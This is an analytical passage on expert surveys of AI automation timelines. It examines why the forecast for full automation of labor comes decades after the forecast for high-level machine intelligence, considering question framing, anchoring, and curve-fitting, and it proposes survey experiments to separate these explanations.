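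The model's predictions are also fairly weak. They were within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for always guessing the average. Broad patterns across thousands of activities may hold despite that much error, but the score for a single activity deserves little weight.

### Ratings from 2024 and 2025

Experts gave all of these ratings before language models became widely useful. *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* (Pew Research Center, 2025) provides a more recent comparison. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences, and 5,410 members of the public. It asked them whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in various occupations over the next 20 years.

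| Occupation | AI experts expecting fewer jobs | US adults expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Factory workers | 60% | 67% |
| Journalists | 60% | 59% |
| Software engineers | 50% | 48% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |

The experts' figures for factory workers and software engineers come from NBC Miami, and the public's from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Entrepreneur's *These 3 Professions Are Most Likely to Vanish* reports that fewer than half of either group expected the number of doctors, mental health therapists or musicians to fall.

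Experts and the public disagreed most about truck drivers. Jeff Gottfried, Pew's associate director of research, links the experts' answer to progress in driverless vehicles. Experts were less worried than the public about teachers and doctors, but more worried about lawyers.

Pew asked about employment, which can fall long before a job can be fully automated. If AI lets five software engineers do the work of ten, companies may employ fewer of them, even though they still need some. Half of Pew's experts could therefore expect fewer software engineers even though ESPAI respondents named computing jobs most often as the last to be automated. Employment can also hold steady for reasons unrelated to what machines can do, such as laws that require a human doctor or parents who want a human teacher.

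In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking about ability. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings from 52 AI experts and 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. They included only tasks that people do on a computer, so the ratings don't cover truck driving or the physical side of surgery.

For each task, the raters judged how much a person and an AI system would need to collaborate "to complete this task effectively". At H1, the bottom of the scale, the system handles the task alone. At H3 the two work as equal partners, and at H5 the system cannot function without continuous human involvement. Workers answered according to what they wanted, and experts according to what current technology allowed.

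The experts rated most tasks H1 in 16 of the 104 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. They rated most tasks H5 in only two, mathematicians and aerospace engineers. Tasks rated H5 typically needed a lot of specialist knowledge and communication with other people.

Some of these ratings differ sharply from the older ranking. Frey and Osborne's model gave travel agents a probability of automation of only 0.099, lower than the 0.15 it gave electricians. By 2025, experts thought AI could do most of a travel agent's computer work alone. Mathematicians moved in the opposite direction, from 135th place in the older ranking to one of the two occupations rated most in need of people. Such rankings can evidently change a lot in 12 years, and the ESPAI respondents were trying to look much further ahead.

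The H5 results for the two occupations rest on few ratings. With about eight tasks per occupation and at least two experts per task, the result for mathematicians may depend on fewer than 20 judgements, and the experts agreed only moderately. The judgements are also about early 2025. The sharp difference between mathematicians and computer programmers is still useful, because both belong to the job family that ESPAI respondents most often named as the last to be automated. It shows that experts consider some jobs in that family easy to automate and others very hard.

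### Where the orderings agree

These studies and the ESPAI largely agree about which jobs will be automated early. Frey and Osborne put cashiers and most transport workers at high risk. Duckworth and colleagues scored transport 3.12 and sales 3.16, well above the average of 2.65 for all activities. Most of Pew's experts expected fewer truck drivers and cashiers, and ESPAI respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to be fully automatable by about 2035.

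There is much less agreement about the other end of the list. Duckworth and colleagues used the same families of occupations into which Grace and colleagues sorted the answers about the last job, so it is possible to put the two side by side:

| Job family | Automatability score, 2019 (1 = lowest) | Times named as last in the 2023 ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Education, training and library | 1.72 | 39 or fewer |
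| Community and social service | 1.83 | 39 or fewer |
| Legal | 1.98 | 39 or fewer |
| Management | 2.17 | 49 |
| Life, physical and social science | 2.37 | 77 |
| Computer and mathematical | 2.42 | 91 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.44 | 39 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 2.75 | 56 |

Science, computing, management and the arts do fairly well in both columns. Healthcare practitioners score slightly above the average for all activities, which seems to contradict the late date for surgeons. But this occupational family also includes pharmacy technicians and people who operate scanners, and surgeons were not among the 70 occupations that Duckworth and colleagues asked their experts about. Only Frey and Osborne's ranking directly supports the late date, and it groups surgeons with physicians.

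The substantive disagreement between the ESPAI and Duckworth and colleagues is over teaching, social work and law. This may be because ESPAI respondents were told to ignore any advantage of being human, while Duckworth and colleagues gave their experts no such instruction. Without it, an expert rating the task of counselling a patient may well count the presence of a person as part of the task.

The form of the question could produce the same difference. When respondents name only the last job they expect to be automated, their answers don't show which job they would put second-last. If everyone put teaching there, nobody would name it, but it would still get a very low score in a study where respondents rate every job.

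The timing of the experts' answers also matters. Teaching and counselling consist largely of conversation, which probably looked much harder for machines in 2019 than in the autumn of 2023. But even after the arrival of language models, the experts consulted by Shao and colleagues in 2025 still associated communication between people with the tasks that most need a human.

Later events can only partly settle such disagreements. Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* reports that changes in hiring and wages have partially confirmed several methods of predicting automation by software and robots. Those changes occur in jobs that technology has already reached, so a method that predicts all of them correctly can still be wrong about which job will be automated last.

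### Reasons that count and reasons that do not

The reasons behind these ratings are of different kinds, and only some of them should affect an ESPAI date. Surgery offers an example of each:

| Reason why a job might be automated late | Example from surgery | Should it affect an ESPAI date? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work in unpredictable conditions | Stopping an unexpected bleed | Yes |
| Goals that are hard to specify or check | Deciding whether an operation is worth its risks | Yes |
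| Understanding and influencing people | Noticing that a patient has misunderstood the options | Yes |
| Cost | A robot operates well but costs more than a surgeon | Yes |
| Law and liability | A hospital cannot insure itself against a robot's mistakes | No |
| Distrust of a machine that works | Patients refuse a robot with a better record than any surgeon | No |
| Preference for a person | A patient wants to hear bad news from a human being | No |

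The first three reasons roughly match Frey and Osborne's obstacles, although goals are hard to specify in much more than creative work. Duckworth and colleagues tentatively suggest that a task is easier to automate when it has a clear measure of success and only one party has to be satisfied. Choosing a research programme meets neither condition, and this may explain better than creativity itself why AI researchers' work would be automated late.

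A job can remain unautomated simply because its workers earn little, since the machine must also be cheaper than they are. Frey and Osborne similarly note that companies may not adopt labour-saving inventions where labour is cheap. Preschool teachers, who had a score of 1.71 in the 2019 ratings and earned just under $30,000 a year, might be protected by both the difficulty of their work and their low pay.

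Laws and resistance from professionals can delay the adoption of automation even where the technology works. Frey and Osborne mention that California and Nevada had to change their laws to allow driverless cars, and that the British government gave up a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it.

Distrust is harder to classify. Of the workers Shao and colleagues surveyed, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work. Among these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable, and about 16% complained that it lacked human qualities. Doubts about accuracy should delay the date if they reflect a real technical failing, but not if people would go on doubting a machine that made fewer mistakes than they do.

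Such distrust could last a long time. In Pew's survey, 63% of US adults said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them, while about half of the experts expected that they would one day. AI researchers may therefore underestimate how long patients would refuse robot surgeons, but given the ESPAI wording, this should not affect their forecasts in that survey.

Experts may rate care and therapy as safe from automation for two different reasons. A therapist has to notice what a client avoids saying, a skill that a machine might or might not acquire. The client may also value being understood by another person, which no improvement in the machine would provide. The ratings do not show which reason the experts had in mind.

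The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, describes a September 2022 exercise in which experts rated AI on occupational tasks by considering a list of the capabilities each task requires. The organisers hoped this would help the experts disregard the setting in which people do the work. Ratings of this kind would fit the ESPAI definitions better than ratings of whole jobs, because a list of capabilities doesn't include things like a patient's wish to see a human doctor.

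Unpredictable bleeding, difficult decisions and frightened patients can explain why surgery would be automated later than truck driving, but not why it would be automated after HLMI, when machines would already be able to handle all three. Only liability, distrust and the preference for a person could keep surgeons at work after that, and the distinction means that none of these should affect the date.

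## Why all occupations are dated decades after all tasks

In the 2023 ESPAI, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap has been at least 56 years in all four surveys. Liability, distrust and a preference for human workers should not affect either date, so something else must explain the gap.

### The dates in each survey

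For the first three surveys, Grace and colleagues report the years by which each forecast reaches 10% and 50%. The last column of the table divides the number of years from the survey year to FAOL by the number from the survey year to HLMI.

| Survey | Chance | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 2025 | 2036 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 2016 | 50% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
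| 2022 | 10% | 2029 | 2050 | 21 | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 50% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 50% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The 2024 dates again come from Portfolio. For full automation of labor (FAOL) in the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues give 2138 in their table but 2136 in their text. The original forecast was 122 years from 2016, which suggests that 2138 is correct and that the 2016 gap between all tasks and all occupations is 77 years rather than 75.

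In the 2023 forecasts, a 10% chance of FAOL was 14 years away and a 10% chance of HLMI was four years away, a ratio of 3.5. For a 50% chance, the waits were 93 and 24 years, a ratio of 3.9. The four-year figure is rounded, so the true ratio at 10% could be anywhere from about 3 to about 4, and the data can't establish that the two ratios are as close as they appear. Still, multiplying the HLMI waits by three to four roughly gives the FAOL forecast at both points.

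The gap between HLMI and the automation of all occupations is 10 years at 10% probability and 69 years at 50%. If respondents expected the last few jobs to take a fixed number of years after HLMI, the gap would be the same at both probabilities. A few people who answered "never" can't be the whole explanation either, because they would delay the 50% year much more than the 10% year.

The ratios don't show whether respondents believe that some jobs are so hard to automate. Someone who does believe it might expect those jobs to be automated quickly if AI progress is fast and slowly if it is slow, which would lengthen short and long waits by the same factor. But questions that merely made people more cautious could have the same effect. The two points also depend on different people, since the 10% year mostly reflects the respondents who expect the fastest progress. And the ratios were clearly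 lower in 2016, so a factor of three or four isn't fixed.

### Whether an occupation is more than its tasks

The argument that FAOL cannot come after HLMI has four steps, which are easiest to follow for a single job:

1. A surgeon's job consists of tasks.
2. When HLMI arrives, unaided machines can do each of those tasks better and more cheaply than surgeons can.
3. Machines that can do every task in a job can do the job.
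4. The same goes for every other job, so by the time HLMI arrives, all occupations are fully automatable.

If the argument is right, then for any year $t$,

$$P(\text{FAOL by } t) \ge P(\text{HLMI by } t),$$

and the 50% year for FAOL should have been 2047 or earlier. HLMI could still come after FAOL, because "every task" may include things that nobody does for a living.

AI Impacts seems to have had this relation in mind. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes all human occupations as "presumably a subset of all tasks". In its questionnaire for the second survey (AI Impacts 2022), a block of questions about jobs has the label "HLMI via jobs", as if it were another way of asking about HLMI.

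The wording of the FAOL question also suggests that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. By the question's definition, FAOL arrives when "machines could be built to carry out the task" at a lower cost and to a higher standard than people, whatever the occupation. Here "the task" is the occupation itself, so being a surgeon is one very large task, and HLMI covers it directly without step 3. "Could be built" also requires less than the HLMI definition, in which machines "can accomplish" every task. If engineers knew how to build a machine surgeon but nobody had built one, surgery would count towards FAOL but arguably not towards HLMI.

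However, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable" in their preprint, and a respondent could reasonably question whether a job is only a collection of tasks. A job might also include at least four other things.

The need for coordination does not obviously explain the gap, because coordinating is itself a task that people do now, so machines must do it better than people before HLMI arrives. In the middle of an operation, for example, a surgeon may have to decide whether to continue, change the plan or call a colleague. A set of machines that each do one thing well might handle this badly, and in that case HLMI would not have arrived yet.

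Another possible explanation for the gap is responsibility. A hospital wants someone to be accountable for a patient's death, and a machine can't be penalised by losing a licence. But the instruction to consider only feasibility excludes this concern. The rest of responsibility is mainly careful judgement about risks, which is a task and so is already covered by the forecast for all tasks.

Jobs also include work that nobody lists. An experienced nurse notices when a patient looks worse than an hour ago, though this task may not appear in any job description. HLMI requires machines to do every task, listed or not, so it should include this one. But respondents may forget such work when they read "every task" and remember it when they picture a nurse at work.

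The last possible explanation is physical work. Surgery requires it, but so do many tasks, and respondents evidently took this into account when they dated tasks individually. They expected it to take 17 years for a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home, compared with ten years or less for most of the 39 tasks. Some of those who dated HLMI may still have thought only of mental work, perhaps because the term contains the word "intelligence".

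So none of the four is a good reason to date FAOL after HLMI, though unlisted work and physical work might explain why respondents did.

Even if a job contains something beyond its tasks, 69 years is a long time for machines to acquire it. Machines that can do every task can also do the engineering needed to combine their skills into a machine surgeon. Many respondents seem to accept something like this when the question starts from HLMI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 282 people to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow. The median answer was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30 years. Another 298 people gave a median 80% chance that, within 30 years of HLMI, it would make technology improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten.

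Being vastly better than people at all professions is a higher standard than full automation of labor (FAOL), which only requires machines to be better and cheaper. Yet the typical respondent thought machines would more likely than not meet the higher standard within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), less than half the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The comparison is rough, because a median answer is not an averaged forecast and some respondents may have taken "machine intelligence" to exclude physical work. But it suggests that mentioning whole professions is not enough on its own to make people add seven decades.

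### Jobs dated after HLMI

The same reversal appears in the dates for surgeon and AI researcher, both of which come after HLMI.

Respondents also expected one mathematics task, solving a long-standing unsolved problem, to take longer than HLMI (27 years against 24). This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the dates for the two jobs. HLMI requires machines to be better than human workers, but human mathematicians had failed to solve the listed problems for decades, so a machine could be somewhat better at mathematics than any person and still need years to solve one. The difference is also only three years, and only about 250 people dated each task.

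That explanation does not work for surgeon and AI researcher, since people already do both jobs. Averaging cannot explain the reversal either. Suppose everyone thought machines were at least as likely to be able to do surgery by any given year as to be able to do every task. Then the averaged curve for surgery would be at least as high as the averaged curve for HLMI in every year, because averaging cannot reverse an order everyone agrees on. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the order should also hold between the two groups, apart from chance and small errors in fitting the curves. At least some people must therefore date surgery later than "every task", or would if they answered both questions.

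A difficulty tail, meaning a small share of tasks that are much harder to automate than the rest, can't explain why the date for surgeons is later than the date for HLMI, because it should delay HLMI just as much as it delays any job. Suppose the economy has 1,000 tasks, and machines will be able to do 990 of them by 2040 but the other ten only in 2100. If surgery includes two of those ten, surgeons become fully automatable in 2100. FAOL also arrives in 2100, and so does HLMI, because HLMI includes the same ten tasks. Truck drivers, whose work might include none of the ten, would be automatable by 2040, so a difficulty tail can explain why their date is earlier than the date for HLMI.

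Disagreement about which job is hardest doesn't explain the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations either. It pushes back the date for the last job, but people should disagree just as much about which task is hardest, and this should push back the date for HLMI in the same way.

A few very hard tasks could still explain part of the gap if respondents forget about them when they date HLMI. In the example, someone who reads "every task" and thinks of the 990 easier ones answers 2040. Someone who has to think about surgery considers one of the other ten and answers 2100. The two might agree about each individual task and differ only because the first took "every task" to mean "nearly every task", a distinction that some other surveys make explicitly.

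Some evidence suggests that people do read HLMI this loosely. AI Impacts changed the definition of HLMI for the 2016 survey, partly because, it says, people might have understood the earlier one to mean "a relatively low level of performance". The change may not have been enough, since Walsh's AI experts, who were asked about a much lower bar, gave the same year for a 50% chance as the 2016 respondents.

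The HLMI date also resembles other forecasts of human-level AI. Grace and colleagues compare it with median forecasts of 2039 on the forecasting website Metaculus, as of 2023, and 2043 from a group of forecasters called Samotsvety. The FAOL date is later than every judgement-based forecast in their comparison. Those forecasts don't all concern the same event, and many set a lower bar than "every task". Their similarity to the HLMI date would make sense if respondents took HLMI to mean human-level AI in the usual, vaguer sense.

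If this is right, the error may be in the HLMI date of 2047, which people often treat as what AI researchers really expect, rather than in the FAOL date of 2116, which they treat as a curiosity. A respondent who has just thought about surgeons could be answering more carefully than one who hasn't thought about any job.

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave a headline forecast of 37 years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the earlier of the two dates. Katja Grace acknowledged that this forecast "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL), which she called conceptually similar.

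### What else differs between the questions

AI Impacts did not set out to test the difference between tasks and occupations, so the two groups' questions differ in several ways at once:

| | People who dated HLMI | People who dated FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Assumption about science | No major negative disruption | None stated |
| Dates given just before, in the same block | None | Four named jobs and one likely to be among the last |
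| Latest horizon in the fixed-years form | 40 years | 50 years |

The horizons differ because of a mistake in the first survey, and the organisers kept the difference so that the results would stay comparable. The difference affects only the fixed-years form.

The assumption about science can't explain much of the gap. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that respondents expect a major disruption to scientific progress, for example from a war or an economic collapse. People dating FAOL could allow for such a disruption, while people dating HLMI had to ignore it.

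Suppose that a disruption would stop automation for good, that respondents thought its chance of happening by time $t$ was $d(t)$, and that FAOL would otherwise arrive together with HLMI. Then

$$F_{\text{FAOL}}(t) = \bigl(1 - d(t)\bigr)\, F_{\text{HLMI}}(t).$$

The published points on the HLMI curve are 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and a straight line between them gives about 30% in 2037. The FAOL forecast for 2037 is only 10%. For a disruption to explain the gap, respondents would have to think it had about a two-thirds chance of happening by then. But the FAOL forecast reaches 50% in 2116, so the chance of a disruption by that year can be at most one half. The chance that a disruption has already happened cannot fall over time, so no belief about a permanent disruption fits both points. A temporary one could fit, but respondents would still have to expect something drastic within 14 years.

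They gave no sign of expecting that elsewhere. People also estimated, without the assumption about science, when machines would be able to do the work of truck drivers and retail salespeople and the 39 tasks. They expected machines to be capable of most of these jobs and tasks within about 12 years.

Chance differences between the two groups, or the choice of conferences, matter even less. In 2023, the dates given by researchers from the two original venues and the four new ones differed by about a quarter of a year for HLMI and about six years for FAOL. This suggests that the FAOL date is less stable, but six years is small compared with the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates.

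When Grace and colleagues tested their questions before the survey, they got the impression that some people understood them differently from how they were written. People may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. The preprint also suggests that some took FAOL to require society to adopt the machines, even though the question's wording requires only feasibility.

Both misreadings could easily delay the date for surgeons, who work with their hands in a heavily regulated profession. But they don't explain the date for AI researchers well, because AI researchers do little physical work and their employers would have every reason to adopt a cheaper and better machine researcher at once. The early dates for truck drivers are also evidence against the idea that respondents were thinking of adoption. Replacing every truck on the road would take many years after the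 first driverless truck worked, yet respondents expected truck drivers to be automated in only 12 years.

### How naming jobs could change a forecast

That leaves the questions about specific jobs. Psychologists have described several ways in which concrete examples change people's estimates, and they predict different things.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. According to this theory, people judge the probability of a description, not of the event behind it, and an event usually seems more likely when its description spells out the ways in which it could happen. If $s(A)$ is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for $A$, and $s(B)$ the strength of the evidence for the alternative, the judged probability of $A$ is

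$$P(A) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Spelling out, or "unpacking", $B$ tends to increase $s(B)$. Suppose a respondent is asked for the chance that all occupations will be automatable by 2060, and finds the case for this and the case for "some job will remain" equally strong. Each has a support of 10, so the respondent answers 50%. If the respondent had first thought about surgeons, AI researchers and everything else as separate ways in which some job could remain, these might have had a support of 6, 5 and 5. The support for "some job will remain" would then be 16 instead of 10, and the probability of FAOL would fall to 10/26, or about 38%, even though the respondent had learned nothing new about AI.

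Unpacking could explain the late dates for FAOL, because the people who gave them had just considered at least two difficult jobs and then had to think of another. If it is the main cause, naming difficult jobs should also make people's HLMI forecasts later, even if nobody is asked to date those jobs. Naming easy jobs should have less effect.

But unpacking does not easily explain the date for surgeons. A respondent can date surgery without thinking about any other job, and so without adding up separate obstacles. To explain the reversal, it has to seem more likely that surgeons will still be needed than that any task at all will remain, even though the second possibility is broader.

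People sometimes judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader category that includes it, which cannot be true. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people thought a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake supplies a cause that people can imagine. Similarly, a robot failing in an operating theatre is easier to imagine than an unspecified task that machines cannot do.

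This is an example of people's general habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This explanation also fits the early date for truck drivers, since driverless vehicles had been in the news for years and respondents could easily picture one succeeding. But almost any result can be explained this way after the fact. Researchers could test the idea more fairly by asking one group how easily they can imagine machines doing various jobs, then checking whether the answers predict another group's dates.

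Anchoring is another possible explanation. People who have just considered a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when the number is irrelevant. Those who dated FAOL had just written down a date for a job they considered one of the last to be automated. If that date was 2090, it could have pulled their answer for FAOL towards 2090. If anchoring is the cause, naming such a job without dating it would not affect the FAOL date, and people who had dated only truck drivers and salespeople would give an earlier date for FAOL.

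Having to think about the last job to be automated cannot explain why surgeon and AI researcher are dated later than all tasks (HLMI), because respondents dated those two occupations first. It also isn't needed to explain why all occupations (FAOL) are dated later than the last job, because consistent answers require that order. The remaining question is why people who dated HLMI did not give similarly late dates.

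Examples can greatly change forecasts about AI. Grace and colleagues cite 2023 work by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity. Two ways of asking produced answers almost a million times apart, with much lower estimates when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and know more about AI, so they may be less easily swayed.

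The ESPAI provides only an indirect test. AI Impacts wrote about the 2016 survey that "asking people about specific jobs massively changes HLMI forecasts". When asked for the probability within a fixed number of years, people who went through the job questions gave a 0.01% chance of full automation within 20 years, while those asked directly about HLMI gave a 10% chance. These are probably medians, because an average of 0.01% would require almost everyone to answer zero. If so, at least half of those asked about FAOL thought it practically impossible within 20 years.

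The difference is striking, but it comes from the same comparison as the gap. The respondents who considered specific jobs also answered a different final question, about all occupations instead of all tasks. AI Impacts may be right that considering specific jobs caused the gap, but the result would look the same if the word "occupation" had caused it.

Grace and colleagues are more careful in the published paper. They write that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, caused by the wording or order of the questions. They add that respondents may see the two as less closely connected, and conclude that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts."

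The respondents' comments might help explain the gap. The 2022 questionnaire had optional boxes after the FAOL question where people could say how they had interpreted the questions and which considerations mattered to them. Grace and colleagues report the dates but not the comments. Even a few dozen comments could show whether people were thinking about regulation, robots or the difficulty of the last job.

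### An estimate from the respondents' own fields

The survey contains one more route to a date, which avoids both "every task" and "every occupation". AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone has worked in an area for $a$ years and thinks it has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance, then at the same pace the rest will take

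$$\frac{a}{f} - a = \frac{a(1-f)}{f}$$

more years. A person who has spent five years on speech recognition and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance would have another 20 years to wait.

The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, or 2042, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. Even 19 years may be too long. The projection assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents in the same survey said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said the first half had been faster. The paper's formula also divides the time worked by the fraction covered, which gives the total time since the person started. If Grace and colleagues did not subtract the years already worked, the remaining wait is shorter still.

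The median projection of 19 years suggests that respondents don't generally see their own fields as a century away from human level. It is weaker support for the HLMI date than it first appears, because it describes a field in the middle, while FAOL depends on the slowest ability that any job requires and HLMI depends on the slowest ability of all. Half of the projections are longer than 19 years, and the median would be the same even if one in ten were longer than 90.

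Human-level performance is also a lower standard than doing something better and more cheaply than people do. Grace and colleagues point out that many areas of AI are methods, such as reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them for good results. Machines might reach human level in every task without that method ever doing so. On the other hand, a list of research areas is unlikely to cover everything people do at work. Grace and colleagues therefore present the projection only as very rough evidence. Publishing the longest projections with their research areas would be more useful for identifying the last jobs to be automated.

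### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more from the anonymized answers that AI Impacts has already published. Nearly all respondents dated four of the 39 tasks, whether they were asked about HLMI or FAOL. About 250 people dated the unsolved mathematics problem, and if AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, roughly 150 of them should also have dated HLMI. If many of them put the problem after HLMI, that order would not come only from comparing different groups. Researchers could also check how closely each person's date for FAOL follows their date for the last job, although a close match could reflect either anchoring or consistency.

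To find the cause, though, someone would have to vary the wording of the final question and the questions before it separately. This requires four versions, two of which AI Impacts already uses:

| Version | If the earlier job questions cause the gap | If the word "occupation" causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone (in use) | Early date | Early date |
| HLMI after the job questions | Late date | Early date |
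| FAOL alone | Early date | Late date |
| FAOL after the job questions (in use) | Late date | Late date |

All four groups should get the assumption about science, or half of each group should. If the job questions and the word "occupation" both matter, the two new versions would give dates in between.

A few more versions could distinguish the psychological explanations. One group could read the names of difficult jobs without forecasting when they will be automated, which should make the FAOL forecast later if unpacking is responsible but not if anchoring is. Another could forecast dates for only truck drivers and retail salespeople before FAOL, which should make the FAOL forecast earlier if people anchor on recent answers. A third could forecast HLMI after a reminder that "every task" includes everything surgeons, nurses and researchers do. A date much later than 2047 would suggest that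 people normally read the HLMI definition too loosely.

None of these versions would show which date respondents would stand by. To find out, researchers should ask the same people for both dates, show them their answers side by side, explain the argument that HLMI implies FAOL, and let them revise. If most moved FAOL earlier to match HLMI, the late dates would look like a product of the questions. If most moved HLMI later, they would really believe that some work is very hard to automate, and the 2047 date for HLMI would be misleading. Some might keep both dates and explain what they think a job contains besides its tasks. The researchers would have to present the argument neutrally when they explain it to respondents, or they might get the answers people thought they wanted.

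AI Impacts already reaches enough people to run the main experiment. In 2023 it collected 2,488 answers about HLMI and FAOL together, enough for about 620 in each of the four versions. The change in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 gives an estimate of the precision. In the fixed-probabilities form, that change was 37.5 years, with an interval from 13 to 62 years, based on only about 100 people from 2022 and perhaps 390 from 2023. If about 310 people per version used this form, and their answers varied as much as before, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be roughly 18 years either way. The experiment could not measure a small effect, but it could easily detect one that accounted for most of a 69-year gap.

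## How answer format and averaging produce very late dates

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2116 date for full automation of labor (FAOL) the same way as the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so the method can explain the gap between the dates only if it affects them differently.

### From three answers to one date

Analysts can't average the respondents' answers directly, because one person gave the chance of FAOL within 20 years and another gave the number of years until the chance is 50%. Grace and colleagues therefore turned each person's three answers into a curve first, using the gamma distribution:

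$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\,dx$$

The shape $k$ determines how suddenly the curve rises, and the scale $\theta$ stretches it over more or fewer years. The term $\Gamma(k)$ makes the curve approach 1. Each person's curve uses the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise the sum of squared differences between the person's three stated probabilities $p_j$ and the curve, $\sum_j (p_j - F(t_j))^2$.

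Suppose a respondent gives FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years, 50% within 70 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve with a shape of 9 and a scale of 8 years comes close, with probabilities of 7%, 51% and 88%. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match all three answers exactly.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and judged more than 15% of the gamma distribution fits extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the overall forecast hardly changed, so the choice of the gamma distribution seems to matter little within the range of years that respondents considered.

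Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's curves, giving the two answer formats equal weight, and found the year in which the average reaches 50%.

### Dates beyond the last year asked about

Adamczewski reports the raw answers that respondents gave in the fixed-years form in 2023:

| Years ahead | HLMI, median | HLMI, average | FAOL, median | FAOL, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 0% | 6% |
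| 20 | 30% | 35% | 2% | 12% |
| 40 | 50% | 55% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 50 | Not asked | Not asked | 10% | 25% |

For HLMI, the average answer passes 50% between the last two horizons. A straight line between them puts the 50% year about 35 years away. The published figure for this form of the question is 34 years, so using fitted curves instead makes little difference here.

For FAOL, the average answer in this format is only 25% at 50 years, the last horizon, so we can't tell from these answers when it would reach 50%. The 2116 date was 93 years away, 43 years beyond the last year these respondents considered. At least half of them gave FAOL a 10% chance or less within 50 years, and their curves after that depend entirely on the fitted shape.

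For a respondent who gave the three median answers, 0%, 2% and 10%, the estimated date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years fits these answers to within about half a percentage point and reaches 50% after 158 years. But people tend to answer in round numbers, and other gamma curves fit almost as well. A curve with a shape of 4 can stay within one and a half points of every answer and reach 50% after 105 years, while one with a shape of 1 can stay within about two points and take 329 years. The three answers therefore fit dates from 2128 to 2352.

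Gamma curves also always approach 100%, so they can't represent a respondent's belief that there is a 30% chance some job will never be automatable. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong forum post by a former AI Impacts employee, makes this point and warns against trusting the fits far into the future. Its author is comfortable reading 2116 as "maybe never". Adamczewski's flexible curves don't remove the problem, because they also have to extrapolate beyond the last answer.

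This affects only about half of the respondents. Those who answered the fixed-probabilities form named years themselves, and the median year they gave for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years away. For many of them, 2116 falls between years they wrote down.

### The two answer forms compared

In the 2023 survey, the 50% year for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years away in the fixed-years form. According to Grace, the gap was similar in the 2022 survey, at 29 years and 46 years. Grace and colleagues say in the preprint that they do not know whether either form is more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

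The difference may arise because people avoid large numbers, though this is only a guess. Reluctance to write a large number of years leads to an early date, while reluctance to write a high probability implies a late one. The difference isn't confined to very uncertain events. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years form gave a 50% chance within 20 years. In the other form, about 85% of respondents gave 20 years or less for a 50% chance.

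Grace and colleagues do not publish separate FAOL dates for the two forms, but Adamczewski's figures show a difference in the same direction. When he reran the original method, the combined FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051, 28 years away. In the fixed-years form alone, linear interpolation between the horizons shows the average answer reaching 20% only after about 39 years. The respondents who named years must therefore have placed the 20% point less than 28 years away on average.

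For a 50% chance, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities form was 70 years, while the median answers in the fixed-years form imply roughly 150 years. These differ by about a factor of two, as for HLMI, but the 150 is an extrapolation. At 10%, where both groups gave direct answers, the medians are much closer, at 40 and 50 years. Much of the apparent difference at 50% may therefore come from the fitted curves rather than what people believe. AI Impacts could check this by adding a 100-year horizon.

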